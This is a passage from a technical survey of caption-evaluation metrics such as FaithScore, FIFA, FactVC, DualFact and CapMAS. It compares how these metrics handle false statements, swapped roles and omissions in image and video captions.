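Similarity scores also have no natural scale. In the FaithScore paper's worked examples, an answer with no false facts has a CLIPScore of 0.34, while an answer about a different photograph has 0.37, though only 86% of its facts are true. FactVC ranked the six activity captioners in the same order as the human annotators did, but its scores ran only from 0.569 to 0.648, while the share of correct sentences ran from 41.3% to 55.8%. So a FactVC score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of a caption is true.

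A single false word may hardly change the score. Caption B has fourteen words. Suppose "fork" has a best match of 0.20, the other thirteen words each have 0.30, and the correct word, "whisk", would also have had 0.30. The false word then lowers $S_f$ from 0.300 to 0.293, which lowers FactVC by about 0.005. The whole-caption similarity falls too, but it has only a quarter of the weight.

Separate verdicts also let an evaluator find out which kinds of statement the verifier gets wrong, rescore a caption with different weights, or remove its false statements, as CapMAS does. A similarity score like FactVC's allows none of this, but it doesn't depend on a decomposer that can make mistakes or on how finely the caption is split.

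### VC-Inspector, a trained evaluator

A newer approach is to train a vision-language model to grade captions directly. Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025), in *VC-Inspector*, had Llama-3.3-70B replace random objects and actions in human captions with plausible alternatives. Each altered caption then got the score

$$1 - \frac{\text{changed objects and actions}}{\text{all objects and actions}},$$

which they converted to a rating from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 44,000 of these captions to predict the rating and name the wrong objects and actions. If caption B were one of them, one of its seven objects and actions would be wrong (the fork), so its score would be 6/7 and its rating 4.

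The training score is a simple form of factual precision, but the finished evaluator reads the whole caption once instead of splitting it and checking each part. It then writes a rating with a short explanation. The whole process takes the smaller model about 0.3 seconds per clip.

The main test used VATEX-Eval, which has human ratings for 15,540 captions of 2,590 videos. Without reference captions, the larger model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 45.99 with the human ratings. The same model without the extra training reached 39.40, EMScore 29.79 and FactVC 29.69. VC-Inspector also had a slightly higher Kendall correlation than G-VEval, which uses GPT-4o to grade captions (42.6 versus 39.4).

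The explanations seem to help. The smaller model's Spearman correlation was 38.18 when trained on ratings alone and 42.45 when trained with explanations. The explanations also provide some of the information FactVC leaves out, because they show which object the evaluator identified as wrong. But they are not always right. Two people rated the explanations for 50 captions, half of which were paired with an explanation meant for a different caption. The score, adjusted downward for the ratings the mismatched explanations received, was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

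The training also covers only objects and actions. Roy Dipta and colleagues say the evaluator doesn't explicitly model attributes, spatial relations or the order of events. Caption C would get a perfect score under the training formula because it names the right objects and actions.

### Why these correlations cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up FaithScore's 48.2, FactVC's 55.1, FIFA's 58.2 and the CapMAS score's 70.2 and declare the last one the best. But a correlation depends on the captions and the raters as well as the metric. The older metrics show this clearly, because several of these studies tested them. All the figures below are Pearson correlations with human ratings of faithfulness or factual accuracy:

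| Metric | FaithScore's test | FIFA's test (writing about a video) | ActivityNet-Fact | YouCook2-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −1.9 | 41.1 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| METEOR | −12.2 | 45.7 | 20.4 | 41.1 |
| ROUGE-L | −8.7 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 36.1 |

METEOR's correlation differs by 58 points between the first two tests, far more than the gaps between the new metrics. FaithScore's result also rose from 48.2 in its own paper to 62.5 in Lee and colleagues' comparison, although the metric itself hadn't improved. The second test used pairs of captions, left out the near-ties and reported Spearman's correlation instead of Pearson's.

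A metric's correlation with human judgment depends heavily on how much the captions vary in quality. Roy Dipta and colleagues built a second test set of 100 captions for cooking videos. Each video has a correct human caption, a caption from a different video and three captions from models. Almost any metric can detect that a caption about grilling fish doesn't belong to a video about pancakes. EMScore reached a Spearman correlation of 73.9 on this set, compared with 29.8 on VATEX-Eval, and VC-Inspector reached 80.3, compared with 46.0.

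Mostly correct captions from similar models are a much harder test, and one closer to what an evaluator faces when choosing between two current models.

The safest comparison is between metrics that scored the same captions in the same study. In such comparisons, FaithScore matched human judgment better than CLIPScore on answers about photographs, and FactVC matched it better than EMScore on the activity and cooking videos. VC-Inspector did better than both FactVC and EMScore on VATEX-Eval. None of these studies ran both FIFA and FactVC, so they don't show whether FIFA is better.

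### What people miss when they read a whole caption

Most of the captions in these tests came from models that are now old. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the annotation company Deccan AI, used six models from 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The models described 196 short clips, and trained annotators corrected the captions. Each caption had an overview of the whole clip and a timeline that described it in short windows. The annotators accepted 752 of 1,144 overviews as written and corrected the other 392.

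Khedia and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could separate the accepted overviews from the rejected ones. They report the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC in the earlier object experiment), which is 0.5 for guessing. BLEU-4 reached 0.510, a rule that preferred shorter overviews reached 0.524, and a measure similar to CIDEr reached 0.528. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the clips and listed the defects in each caption, reached 0.558.

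This result is poor, but it doesn't measure statement-by-statement checking, because the study didn't run FaithScore or any similar metric, and Gemini listed defects without first splitting the caption into statements. Gemini's defect count also covered the timeline, while the human verdict covered only the overview. Since 35% of the accepted overviews came with at least one timeline window that the same annotator rejected, the 0.558 may understate how well Gemini could judge an overview alone. The figure is also based on only 949 captions from five of the models, one of which was Gemini itself.

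The study's other main finding affects how researchers should collect human ratings. Annotators recorded more errors when they went through the timeline window by window than when they read the overview:

| Error | Captions with the error, overview | Captions with the error, windows |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or shot | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% |
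| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% |

In a camera error, the model describes the camera's movement as something that happens in the scene. In one clip, the camera moved toward some small dark balls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the balls as rolling toward the foreground.

The comparison is imperfect because the timeline is a separate, longer text with more room for errors, and it has a field for describing the shot, which the overview lacks. Khedia and colleagues think this field explains why camera errors increased more than the others. They attribute the increase across all error types to closer reading, though the extra text could also explain some of it.

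If people overlook errors when they rate a whole caption, a metric that correctly catches those errors will correlate less well with their ratings. Annotators are less likely to miss an error when they mark individual facts, as FaithScore's did, but their ratings then depend on the same way of splitting captions as the metric. A more informative test would collect both kinds of judgment for the same captions, from different people. Researchers could then see whether a metric disagrees with the overall ratings because its verdicts are wrong or because the raters missed something.

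## Errors about who did what to what

Caption C says the cook is pouring eggs into milk instead of milk into eggs. A mistake like this can disappear when the decomposer splits the caption, when the verifier checks the statements, or when the metric averages the verdicts.

### When splitting loses the link

Jing and colleagues describe the problem in their paper on FIFA. A video shows two people, one in red clothes and the other in a blue hat. The caption mentions two people but puts the red clothes and the blue hat on the same one. A decomposer might write these statements:

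1. There are two people.
2. There are red clothes.
3. There is a blue hat.
4. One person wears red clothes.
5. One person wears a blue hat.

All five are true, so the caption scores 100%. Even a perfect verifier wouldn't help, because the mistake is no longer in the list. In logical notation, the caption claims

$$\exists x\,\big(\text{red}(x) \wedge \text{hat}(x)\big),$$

meaning that somebody wears both. The fourth and fifth statements together claim only

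$$\exists x\,\text{red}(x)\;\wedge\;\exists y\,\text{hat}(y),$$

which is still true if $x$ and $y$ are different people.

The link is lost because "one person" fits both people in the video. If a caption of the cooking clip called the bowl yellow when only the lemon is yellow, the statement "The bowl is yellow" would still be false, because the clip has only one bowl. The risk is highest in scenes with several people or similar objects.

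Very fine splitting can do the same to an action. Suppose a decomposer split the pouring in caption C into "The cook pours something," "The cook uses eggs" and "The cook uses milk." All three are true. The seven-statement list used so far keeps the error because one of its statements, "The cook pours the eggs into the milk," includes the action and both ingredients.

### FIFA's event-level facts

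FIFA adds event-level facts to the atomic ones to restore lost links. The decomposer starts with an atomic fact, such as "a person runs out of a door," and adds details from elsewhere in the caption about the people and objects in it. If the person looks sad and the door is green, the event-level fact is "a sad person runs out of a green door." For the two-person video, it would be "a person in red clothes wears a blue hat." This is false, so the caption's score falls from 5/5 to 5/6.

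Event-level facts catch binding errors when the wrongly joined details belong to the people or objects in one event. They are less reliable when a caption confuses two people across events. For example, a caption might say that the man who opened the door later plays the piano, when a different man plays it. To catch this error, the decomposer would have to include in the statement about the piano that the man playing it had opened the door. FIFA's definition allows this, and one worked example in its prompt joins several actions (a man walks into a room and sits down, and a dog follows him).

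The other worked examples include event-level facts inconsistently. A caption about a male skateboarder attempting a trick on a ramp has three, but each leaves out one of the details. The example about three people and an elephant has six among its fourteen facts. Another, about children sitting in the grass, two of whom hold a Frisbee, has none, although a captioner could easily get wrong which children hold it. A decomposer that imitates these examples will probably miss some of the links.

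Event-level facts scored low in FIFA's tests of two video models, which Jing and colleagues take as a sign that such facts are needed:

| Type of fact | Video-LLaMA | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Actions | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| Event-level facts | 59.0% | 57.1% |

But a statement that joins several claims is false if any one of them is false, so it would score lower even if the models never made a binding error. If errors in actions and attributes were independent, a statement joining one of each would be true 54% of the time for Video-LLaMA and 61% for Video-LLaVA. The event-level scores are close to these figures. A better test would remove the event-level facts and check whether FIFA's correlation with human ratings falls, but Jing and colleagues don't report one.

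### When the verifier accepts the swapped version

Splitting a caption into statements leaves "The cook pours the eggs into the milk" intact, so the verifier has to catch the error. A verifier that mostly checks whether the named things are visible will accept the statement.

*VELOCITI*, a 2025 benchmark by Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues, tested how often this happens. Models were shown ten-second film clips and asked whether a caption matched. A model got credit only if it said yes to a true caption and no to a false version of it, so guessing would score 25%. In one clip, a man in grey pants spins on one leg. One false caption says the spinner is a warrior in brown, who isn't in the clip, and another says it is a man in a black hat, who does appear in it.

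| | Wrong person is absent from the clip | Wrong person is in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 64.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 44.7% |
| People | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Every model did worse when the wrong person was in the clip, while people did about equally well whether or not that person was there. Each figure comes from only about 150 samples, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score dropped by almost the same amount on the full set (from 63.7% to 45.4%).

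Some models accepted captions far too readily. Across the benchmark's seven tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 95.8% of the true captions but rejected only 25.4% of the false versions paired with the captions it accepted. GPT-4o was more cautious, accepting 64.5% of the true captions and rejecting 72.3% of the false versions paired with those.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better on similar tests. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts colored boxes around two people in a film clip and asks what one of them is doing. The other person's action is always among the three wrong answers. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 76.0% of the time and humans 92.4%. When they answered wrongly, 13 of 16 models picked the other person's action more often than chance would predict. They apparently recognized the action but attached it to the wrong person.

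A second task in ActionLens is to identify which of two people plays which part in an exchange. GPT-5.2 scored 70.0%, the open model Qwen3.5-27B 76.4% and people 92.8%. The questions cover both conversation (talking and listening) and visible actions, but the clips are silent, so some errors may come from being unable to tell who is speaking.

The boxes probably make ActionLens easier than checking a caption, because a caption has to identify people in words. When Faure and colleagues replaced the boxes with descriptions such as "leftmost person," accuracy on the first task fell by 1.15 to 6.50 points across the five models they tried.

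Still images with only two people are even easier. For *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) generated 192 images in which a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse. They asked models whether a sentence described the roles correctly, using sentences in six languages and with either person mentioned first. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally scored high. Some models did very badly when the sentence named the person acted upon first. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 6.8% on such sentences in German, where guessing would give 50%.

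The newest closed models may have even less trouble. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of which object is which in a video. GPT-5.5 scored 94% and 96% on two of its tasks, and GPT-6.1 solved both. A model must keep track of objects to get their roles right, but judging roles is a separate skill.

So VELOCITI's figures are a poor guide to the best verifiers of late 2026. They are more relevant to the small open models an evaluator might choose to check every statement cheaply. The three tests of roles also focus on people, so they provide little evidence about whether a verifier can tell which of two ingredients went into the other.

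### Asking the verifier a different question

A model that accepts a swapped caption may still have the information needed to reject it. In ROLECUE, InternVL3.5-8B correctly identified who was acting in 99.4% of the images, and it correctly interpreted every Japanese sentence that named the person acted upon first. But it correctly judged whether such a sentence matched an image only 54.5% of the time. It accepted 99.4% of the matching sentences and 90.3% of the mismatched ones.

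Abtahi and Maksud improved this model's answers in two ways. The first was to ask separately who acts in the image and who acts in the sentence, then compare the two answers outside the model, which raised accuracy from 54.5% to 99.4%. The second was to require more confidence before counting an answer as yes. With a threshold chosen on labeled examples of other actions, accuracy rose to 87.8%.

Asking for both steps in a single prompt didn't work nearly as well. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on one set of Japanese sentences fell from 62.5% to 54.2% when it was told to identify the two agents before answering.

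A caption metric could use the first method by replacing "Does the cook pour eggs into milk?" with "What does the cook pour?" and "What does the cook pour it into?" It would then have to match free-form answers to the caption, which is harder than matching "red" or "blue." For example, the verifier might answer "the mixture" instead of "eggs."

VELOCITI's results suggest that a metric could also generate a swapped version of each relation and accept the original only if the verifier gives "yes" a higher probability for it than for the swapped version. For caption C, it would compare eggs poured into milk with milk poured into eggs. On VELOCITI's test where the false caption substitutes another person from the same clip, LLaVA-OneVision-72B gave "yes" a higher probability for the true caption in 83.3% of pairs, but answered correctly for both captions in only 45.4%. Guessing would give 50%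 and 25%.

The comparison wouldn't work for relations that are true in both directions, such as "stands next to," and it could wrongly accept a relation when both versions are false. It would also double the number of relation checks. Still, it looks worth trying because it needs no new training.

### What the average does to caption C

If the verifier rejects the swapped pouring, caption C scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it accepts it, C scores 1.00, the same as the correct caption A. The verdict on the statement that matters most to a cook changes the score by only 0.14.

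Even with the error caught, C scores higher than B (0.71). A swap lowers the score even less in a longer caption. With 30 statements, one caught swap still leaves a score of 0.97.

Since verifiers also reject some true statements, a score of 0.86 could mean that the caption has a swap or that the verifier failed to detect the whisk.

### DualFact's roles and relations

DualFact keeps relations from being averaged with everything else by scoring them separately. From "Stir the soup with a spoon in the pot," Oguz and colleagues derive two lists:

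| Role facts | Relational facts |
|---|---|
| Action = stirring | stir(soup) |
| Ingredient = soup | stir(with spoon) |
| Tool = spoon | stir(in pot) |
| Location = pot | |

Role facts, which the paper calls conceptual facts, record what a step involves. Relational facts, which it calls contextual facts, record how the action uses those things. For caption C, a verifier could reasonably accept "Ingredient is eggs," since the eggs are an ingredient, but it should reject "pour(eggs)," because the cook pours the milk.

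The paper also writes relations with several arguments, such as "stir(mixture, bowl)," but its annotators recorded pairs of an action and one argument. Like the statements about the red clothes and the blue hat, these pairs can fail to show what belongs together. Suppose a cook pours milk into eggs and later pours the eggs into a pan. The caption "The cook pours milk into a pan" gives pour(milk) and pour(into pan), both true of the video as a whole. DualFact avoids this by using clips that show one action each. For an uncut video, a metric would have to keep each action's arguments together.

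People often leave arguments out, as in "Stir it," so the annotators filled in the ones they could see. They weren't allowed to add a spoon just because people usually stir with one.

The result is two datasets:

| | YouCook3 | CraftBench |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cooking | Making furniture and other useful objects |
| Videos | 500 | 220 |
| Clips | 4,370 | 3,203 |
| Arguments filled in | 6,673 | 4,020 |
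| Role facts | 12,393 | 8,665 |
| Relational facts | 10,068 | 6,537 |

YouCook3 splits the captions of an older collection, YouCook2, into single actions. Annotators wrote new captions for CraftBench, using the narrator's instructions as a guide but giving priority to what was visible. Annotators filled in about 1.5 arguments per clip in YouCook3 and 1.3 in CraftBench. Agreement between annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for the filled-in arguments, 0.92 for role facts and 0.97 for relational facts.

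Neither list includes the person who acts, because instructional captions are usually commands. DualFact also leaves out colors and other attributes. It therefore can't represent the error in FIFA's two-person example, which makes it more a complement to event-level facts than a replacement for them.

The verifier's training has a more surprising gap. A language model wrote the false facts from a prompt that lists five ways to make a relation false. It can change the action, the object, the tool, the location, or both the action and the object. None of these swaps two things that are already in the step. The prompt even forbids reusing words from the true facts, which would rule out a swap. (Taken literally, it would also rule out some of the five listed changes, which keep the original verb or object.)

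A verifier can do well on this training data by learning to recognize mentions of things that are absent, such as a peeler in a clip where nobody uses one. The data has no examples of captions that swap the roles of two things, such as milk and eggs, although Oguz and colleagues list this kind of swap among the errors they want to detect.

Adding swaps would be fairly easy. *BEiTScore* (2026), a metric for image captions, includes a prompt for swapping the subject and object of a caption with a language model. But its examples include a table sitting on a boy and a book holding a woman, which a model could reject without the image. Swaps that are as plausible as the original, like eggs poured into milk, would be better training data because only the video shows which version is right.

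### Testing the relational score

In DualFact's human study, people checking facts against the video accepted 84.30% of the role facts but only 60.34% of the relational facts, which is a good reason to score relations separately.

The paper doesn't give the number of facts people judged, but the percentages would fit 172 role facts and 116 relational facts. With samples of that size, the 24-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. The study doesn't show how many of the rejected relations were swaps, because DualFact counts both swaps and irrelevant mentions as salience errors.

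The relational score itself does less well. The table shows how closely several scores matched human judgments of correctness (DualFact's paper doesn't multiply correlations by 100):

| Score | Evidence | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualFact, role facts | Reference caption | 0.534 | 0.429 |
| DualFact, relational facts | Reference caption | 0.460 | 0.368 |
| DualFact, role facts | Video | 0.423 | 0.279 |
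| DualFact, relational facts | Video | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| EMScore | Reference caption | 0.327 | 0.280 |
| EMScore | Video | 0.312 | 0.019 |

Of DualFact's four scores, the relational score checked against the video should be the best at catching caption C, but it has the lowest correlation. Distinguishing a Spearman correlation of 0.222 from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 80 captions, and the paper doesn't report how many it used.

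Oguz and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to a ceiling effect. When the evidence is the video, both people and the metric accept most facts, so nearly all captions get high scores. The ranking then depends on small differences that are mostly noise. Scores based on reference captions are more spread out, so the metric's ranking can more easily match the human one.

A ceiling effect is a plausible explanation for role facts, most of which both people and the verifier accepted. It's much less convincing for relations, where the human judgments were far below a ceiling. The metric reached 95.78% on relations mainly because its verifier accepted ones that people rejected, so the ceiling effect doesn't excuse the verifier's failure.

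The results with reference captions also count against the explanation. When people had only the reference caption, they accepted 21.55% of the relations. That is further from an even split than 60.34%, but the relational score still reached a Spearman correlation of 0.368 in that setting.

The paper doesn't make clear whether it compared all four scores with the same human ratings. If it compared each score with ratings based on the same evidence the score used, the scores based on reference captions had an easier task, because both the people and the metric were comparing two short texts and didn't have to interpret a video.

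Rescoring the same captions with a stronger verifier, with everything else unchanged, could settle the matter. If the correlation rose a lot, the old verifier was the main problem. If the new verifier agreed with people on individual relations but the correlation stayed low, a lack of variation between captions would be a better explanation.

### Do simpler metrics need typed facts?

A defender of FaithScore or FIFA could reply that both already extract relations. Either could extract the statement "The cook pours the eggs into the milk" from caption C, and a good verifier would reject it. On this view, the problem is the verifier and the averaging, and fixing them doesn't require a new way of representing facts.

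I think this reply is mostly right. An evaluator can sort FaithScore's or FIFA's statements by category and report the relations separately, which is much of what DualFact's second score does. FIFA's paper already reports results by type of fact.

The representation still affects the score somewhat. The table compares captions B and C under several schemes, on the assumption that FIFA's decomposer adds one event-level fact about what the cook pours into a bowl of what.

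| What the metric counts | Caption B | Caption C, swap caught | Caption C, swap missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven statements | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Seven statements and one event-level fact | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The two relations only | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DualFact's pairs, with "bowl" as the destination | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DualFact's pairs, with the ingredient as the destination | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1.00 |

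Only the last scheme ranks C below B. It splits the pouring into pour(eggs) and pour(into milk), and both are false, so the swap counts as two errors. If the extractor produces pour(into bowl) instead of pour(into milk), the second pair is true and C no longer ranks below B. Giving relations more weight in the seven-statement list can't rank C below B, because each caption has one false relation and B also has a false object.

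None of the schemes helps if the verifier misses the swap. In every row, C then gets a perfect score.

A better verifier would therefore probably help more than a better representation, and an independent test of FIFA also suggests this. For *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) collected 2,000 pairs of answers about videos, each with a true answer and a false one that differs from it in one detail. FIFA rejected 88.88% of the false answers but accepted only 44.25% of the true ones, and it judged both correctly in 34.63% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, judging each answer as a whole, got both right in 83.63% of pairs, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 73.00%.

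The comparison is only indirect evidence about roles. Chen and colleagues include wrong actions and wrong spatial relations but have no category for swapped roles. They also ran FIFA with its original settings, so the gap combines the effects of splitting and of an older verifier. A more direct test would run FIFA and DualFact with the same current verifier on captions with plausible role swaps. Oguz and colleagues compared DualFact's correlations with those of CIDEr, BERTScore and EMScore, but not with those of FaithScore or FIFA.

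## What a caption leaves out

Caption D, "A cook stirs with a whisk," scores 3/3, the same 100% as caption A's 7/7. The missing milk, eggs, bowl and pouring don't lower the score, because the decomposer lists only what the caption mentions. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for video captions, points out that a model can avoid falsehoods by writing nothing.

A precision score even rewards leaving things out. Adding a statement lowers the expected score whenever that statement is less likely to be true than the caption's current average. If every statement so far is true, adding any uncertain one lowers the expected score. A model that assigns a 90% probability to the cook pouring milk would then score higher on average by leaving it out.

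### Length is a weak substitute

Jing and colleagues suggest reporting average answer length alongside FaithScore results. This reveals extreme cases, such as a model that writes ten words where others write two hundred. But length is a poor measure of content. Caption E, about the lemon, has nine words, while D has only six even though it describes part of the cooking step.

The evidence on whether longer captions omit less is mixed for real captions. Rawal and colleagues tested 23 video models, most of them small open ones, and found almost no correlation (0.09) between a model's average caption length and how much it omitted. *VCapsBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest of its ten models wrote much longer captions than the weakest and covered more. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote shorter captions than NVILA-8B and still covered more. A caption needs some length to cover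 a lot, but a long caption can also repeat itself or get things wrong.

### Accurate captions that cover little

For the CapMAS paper, Lee and colleagues asked eight models to describe images "in a very detailed manner" and scored factuality and coverage separately. Coverage was the share of questions about the image that a language model could answer from the caption alone. Five of the eight show the range:

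| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | 85.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4V | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.9 | 43.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 67.6 | 46.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 44.4 | 30.3 |

Idefics2-8B had the highest factuality of the eight models and the lowest coverage. Anyone choosing a captioner by factuality alone would pick it over GPT-4V, whose captions answered about four times as many questions. Even InstructBLIP, which had the lowest factuality, covered more than twice as much as Idefics2-8B. Lee and colleagues conclude that Idefics2-8B's training taught it to give short answers, and report that using a chattier version didn't change this conclusion.

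The ranking of models can also depend on how factuality and coverage are combined. Idefics2-8B scores higher than InstructBLIP on the ordinary average (49 to 37) but lower on the harmonic mean (23 to 36), which stays low if either number is low.

### What happens when a system deletes the failures

Using the verdicts to correct captions can also raise precision without improving coverage. The language model that rewrites captions for CapMAS receives the original caption and the verdicts, but not the image. For caption B it can delete the fork, leaving "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs," but nothing in its input shows that the utensil was a whisk. If the verifier also wrongly rejects the pouring, the corrected caption is close to caption D.

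Suppose again that a verifier accepts a share $s$ of the true statements and catches a share $c$ of the false ones, and that a caption's precision is $p$. If the system deletes everything that fails, the new precision is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)},$$

and the caption keeps only a share $s$ of its true statements. With $s$ and $c$ both at 85%, a precision of 0.80 rises to 0.96, but 15% of the true content is gone.

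Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-4V's captions show how much depends on the checker:

| Checker | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original captions) | 77.1 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83.3 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 85.3 | 48.4 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 82.1 | 53.5 |

With LLaVA-NeXT-13B as the checker, factuality rose the most, but coverage fell by about a tenth. According to Lee and colleagues, the weaker checkers rejected many things that GPT-4V had correctly recognized. With InternVL as the checker, factuality rose by five points without reducing coverage. InternVL is arguably the best of the three checkers, but it would rank last on factuality alone.

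Some of the gain in the factuality score may come from deleting true statements. GPT-4o, which computes the score, rejects many true statements that are hard to confirm, so a checker that deletes them raises the score without making the caption more accurate.

The trade also depends on CapMAS's threshold $\pi$, where a lower value means a stricter check. In the next table, each model both wrote and checked the captions, and each cell gives factuality and then coverage:

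| Model | No correction | $\pi = 1.0$ | $\pi = 0.5$ | $\pi = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 62.1 / 48.5 | 77.9 / 45.8 | 79.9 / 42.1 | 80.5 / 39.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 65.5 / 48.2 | 75.9 / 47.3 | 78.8 / 46.0 | 81.7 / 42.5 |

For both models, the lenient setting raises factuality much more than it lowers coverage. LLaVA-NeXT-13B gains almost 16 points of factuality and loses under three points of coverage. Moving from there to the strictest setting adds another 2.6 points of factuality but loses 6.2 points of coverage. The same move gains InternVL 5.8 points of factuality and loses 4.8 points of coverage, presumably because its confidence separates true statements from false ones more reliably. Someone who looked only at factuality would choose the strictest setting for both models.

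Other methods affect coverage and factuality differently. SPARC, which adjusts how a model attends to the image while writing, raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 34.3 to 44.9 and lowered its factuality from 52.8 to 50.2. A comparison of factuality alone would show only the small drop. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4V revise its own captions three times, factuality fell from 77.1 to 69.8 and coverage from 53.5 to 49.7.

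### Coverage needs a list from outside the caption

The statements used to measure precision come from the caption itself. Measuring coverage requires a second list, of things the caption should have mentioned, and the image alone can't provide it. You can tell from the cooking clip whether there is a fork, but not whether a caption should mention the color of the bowl. There is no natural limit to the true things one could write about the clip, so someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

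Researchers have measured faithfulness and coverage together for some time. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored both and extended CHAIR from objects to attributes and relations. Current methods get the outside list of what a caption should mention from questions, a human caption or an explicit set of required facts.

### Questions answered from the caption alone

If a caption captures everything in an image, a reader who has only the caption should be able to answer questions about the image. Lee and colleagues built their coverage test on this idea. They had GPT-4o write more than 50 questions for each of 400 images and used a program to remove near-duplicates. People then fixed or deleted questions that were ambiguous, flawed or answerable from common knowledge, and marked the correct answers. This left 19,899 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. Their subjects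 range from what is at the center of the photo to the texture of a table in the foreground.

Most of the effort is human work on thousands of questions. An evaluator can reuse the questions for any number of captioning models, but only with those 400 images.

A language model can also guess. Given only caption D, it might well answer that the bowl contains eggs, because people often whisk eggs. Rawal and colleagues found signs of this in an existing test of video hallucination, where GPT-4o answered 32.5% of a sample of question pairs correctly without the video, compared with 25% for random guessing. The usual remedy is to let the reader decline to answer. *AVoCaDO* (2025), which introduces a captioning model for video with sound, tells the reader not to answer if the caption lacks the information, and counts such questions as wrong. Lee and colleagues' reader must often have declined as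 well, because Idefics2-8B scored 13.4% on questions with at most four options, where random guessing would score at least 25%.

Zhang and colleagues use declined questions to separate omissions from errors. VCapsBench has 109,796 questions about 5,677 short videos, and the reader answers "yes," "no" or "unanswerable." With $N_+$ right answers, $N_-$ wrong answers and $N$ questions in total,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_+ + N_-}{N}, \qquad \text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_-}{N_+ + N_-}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{N_+}{N}.$$

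Accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by one minus inconsistency. Coverage alone includes answers based on false content. For example, caption B leads the reader to answer "no" when asked whether the cook stirs with a whisk. That answer is wrong, but it still counts toward B's coverage.

Four of the ten models show why the separation is useful:

| Captioning model | Inconsistency | Coverage | Accuracy |
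|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 10.1% | 53.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 70.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 74.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 85.5% | 76.7% |

All four models got about 90% of the covered questions right. A score based only on errors could hardly distinguish LLaVA-Video-7B from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini's coverage was 32 points higher. Some of Gemini's lead may come from how the questions were made. Zhang and colleagues used captions by Gemini models, among others, as source material, and a model is likely to do well on questions about things it tends to mention.

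Later benchmarks reduce the work of writing questions or check the questions more carefully. *CodecCap* (2026) collects 9,443 questions from eight existing video benchmarks and draws a balanced set of 1,000 from them. *Putting Captions to the Test* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses human-verified questions of ten types and reports that the results match human judgment better than existing metrics do.

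Recent results suggest that a strong model doesn't necessarily write captions with high coverage. *Reviso* (2026) has Gemini 3.1 Pro answer questions from several models' captions. On LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos, Gemini answered 41.2% of the questions correctly from its own captions and 47.1% from those of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It answered 52.0% correctly from the captions of the Reviso model, which builds on Qwen3.5-9B.

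A wrong answer can also come from an error by the model reading the caption. In *OACap* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B answered 86.7% of the Video-MME benchmark's questions correctly when it watched the videos. When it had only its own captions, it averaged 68.4%, with 76.2% for short videos, 65.4% for medium ones and 63.5% for long ones. The gap of about 18 points is a rough estimate of what the captions lost. The questions that the model missed even with the video are weak evidence about the captions.

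### Matching a human caption in both directions

ARGUS uses a detailed human caption of each video as its reference. Its 500 videos last 26 seconds on average, and the human captions average 477 words. To find hallucinations, GPT-4o checks whether the human caption supports each sentence of the model's caption. To find omissions, it checks whether the model's caption supports each sentence of the human one.

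For each sentence, GPT-4o gives a type (summary, visual description or action), a verdict (supported, contradicted or undetermined) and the line in the other caption used as evidence. A sentence without support adds a penalty of 1, and a supported one adds nothing unless it describes an action out of order. Each pair of actions in the wrong order adds $\lambda = 0.1$. A program then looks for the matching between the two captions with the lowest total penalty, so that one invented event doesn't make all the real ones look out of order.

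Rawal and colleagues divide this total by the highest cost they consider possible:

$$\text{cost} = 100 \times \frac{\text{lowest total cost}}{(n-d) + \lambda\,\frac{d(d-1)}{2}},$$

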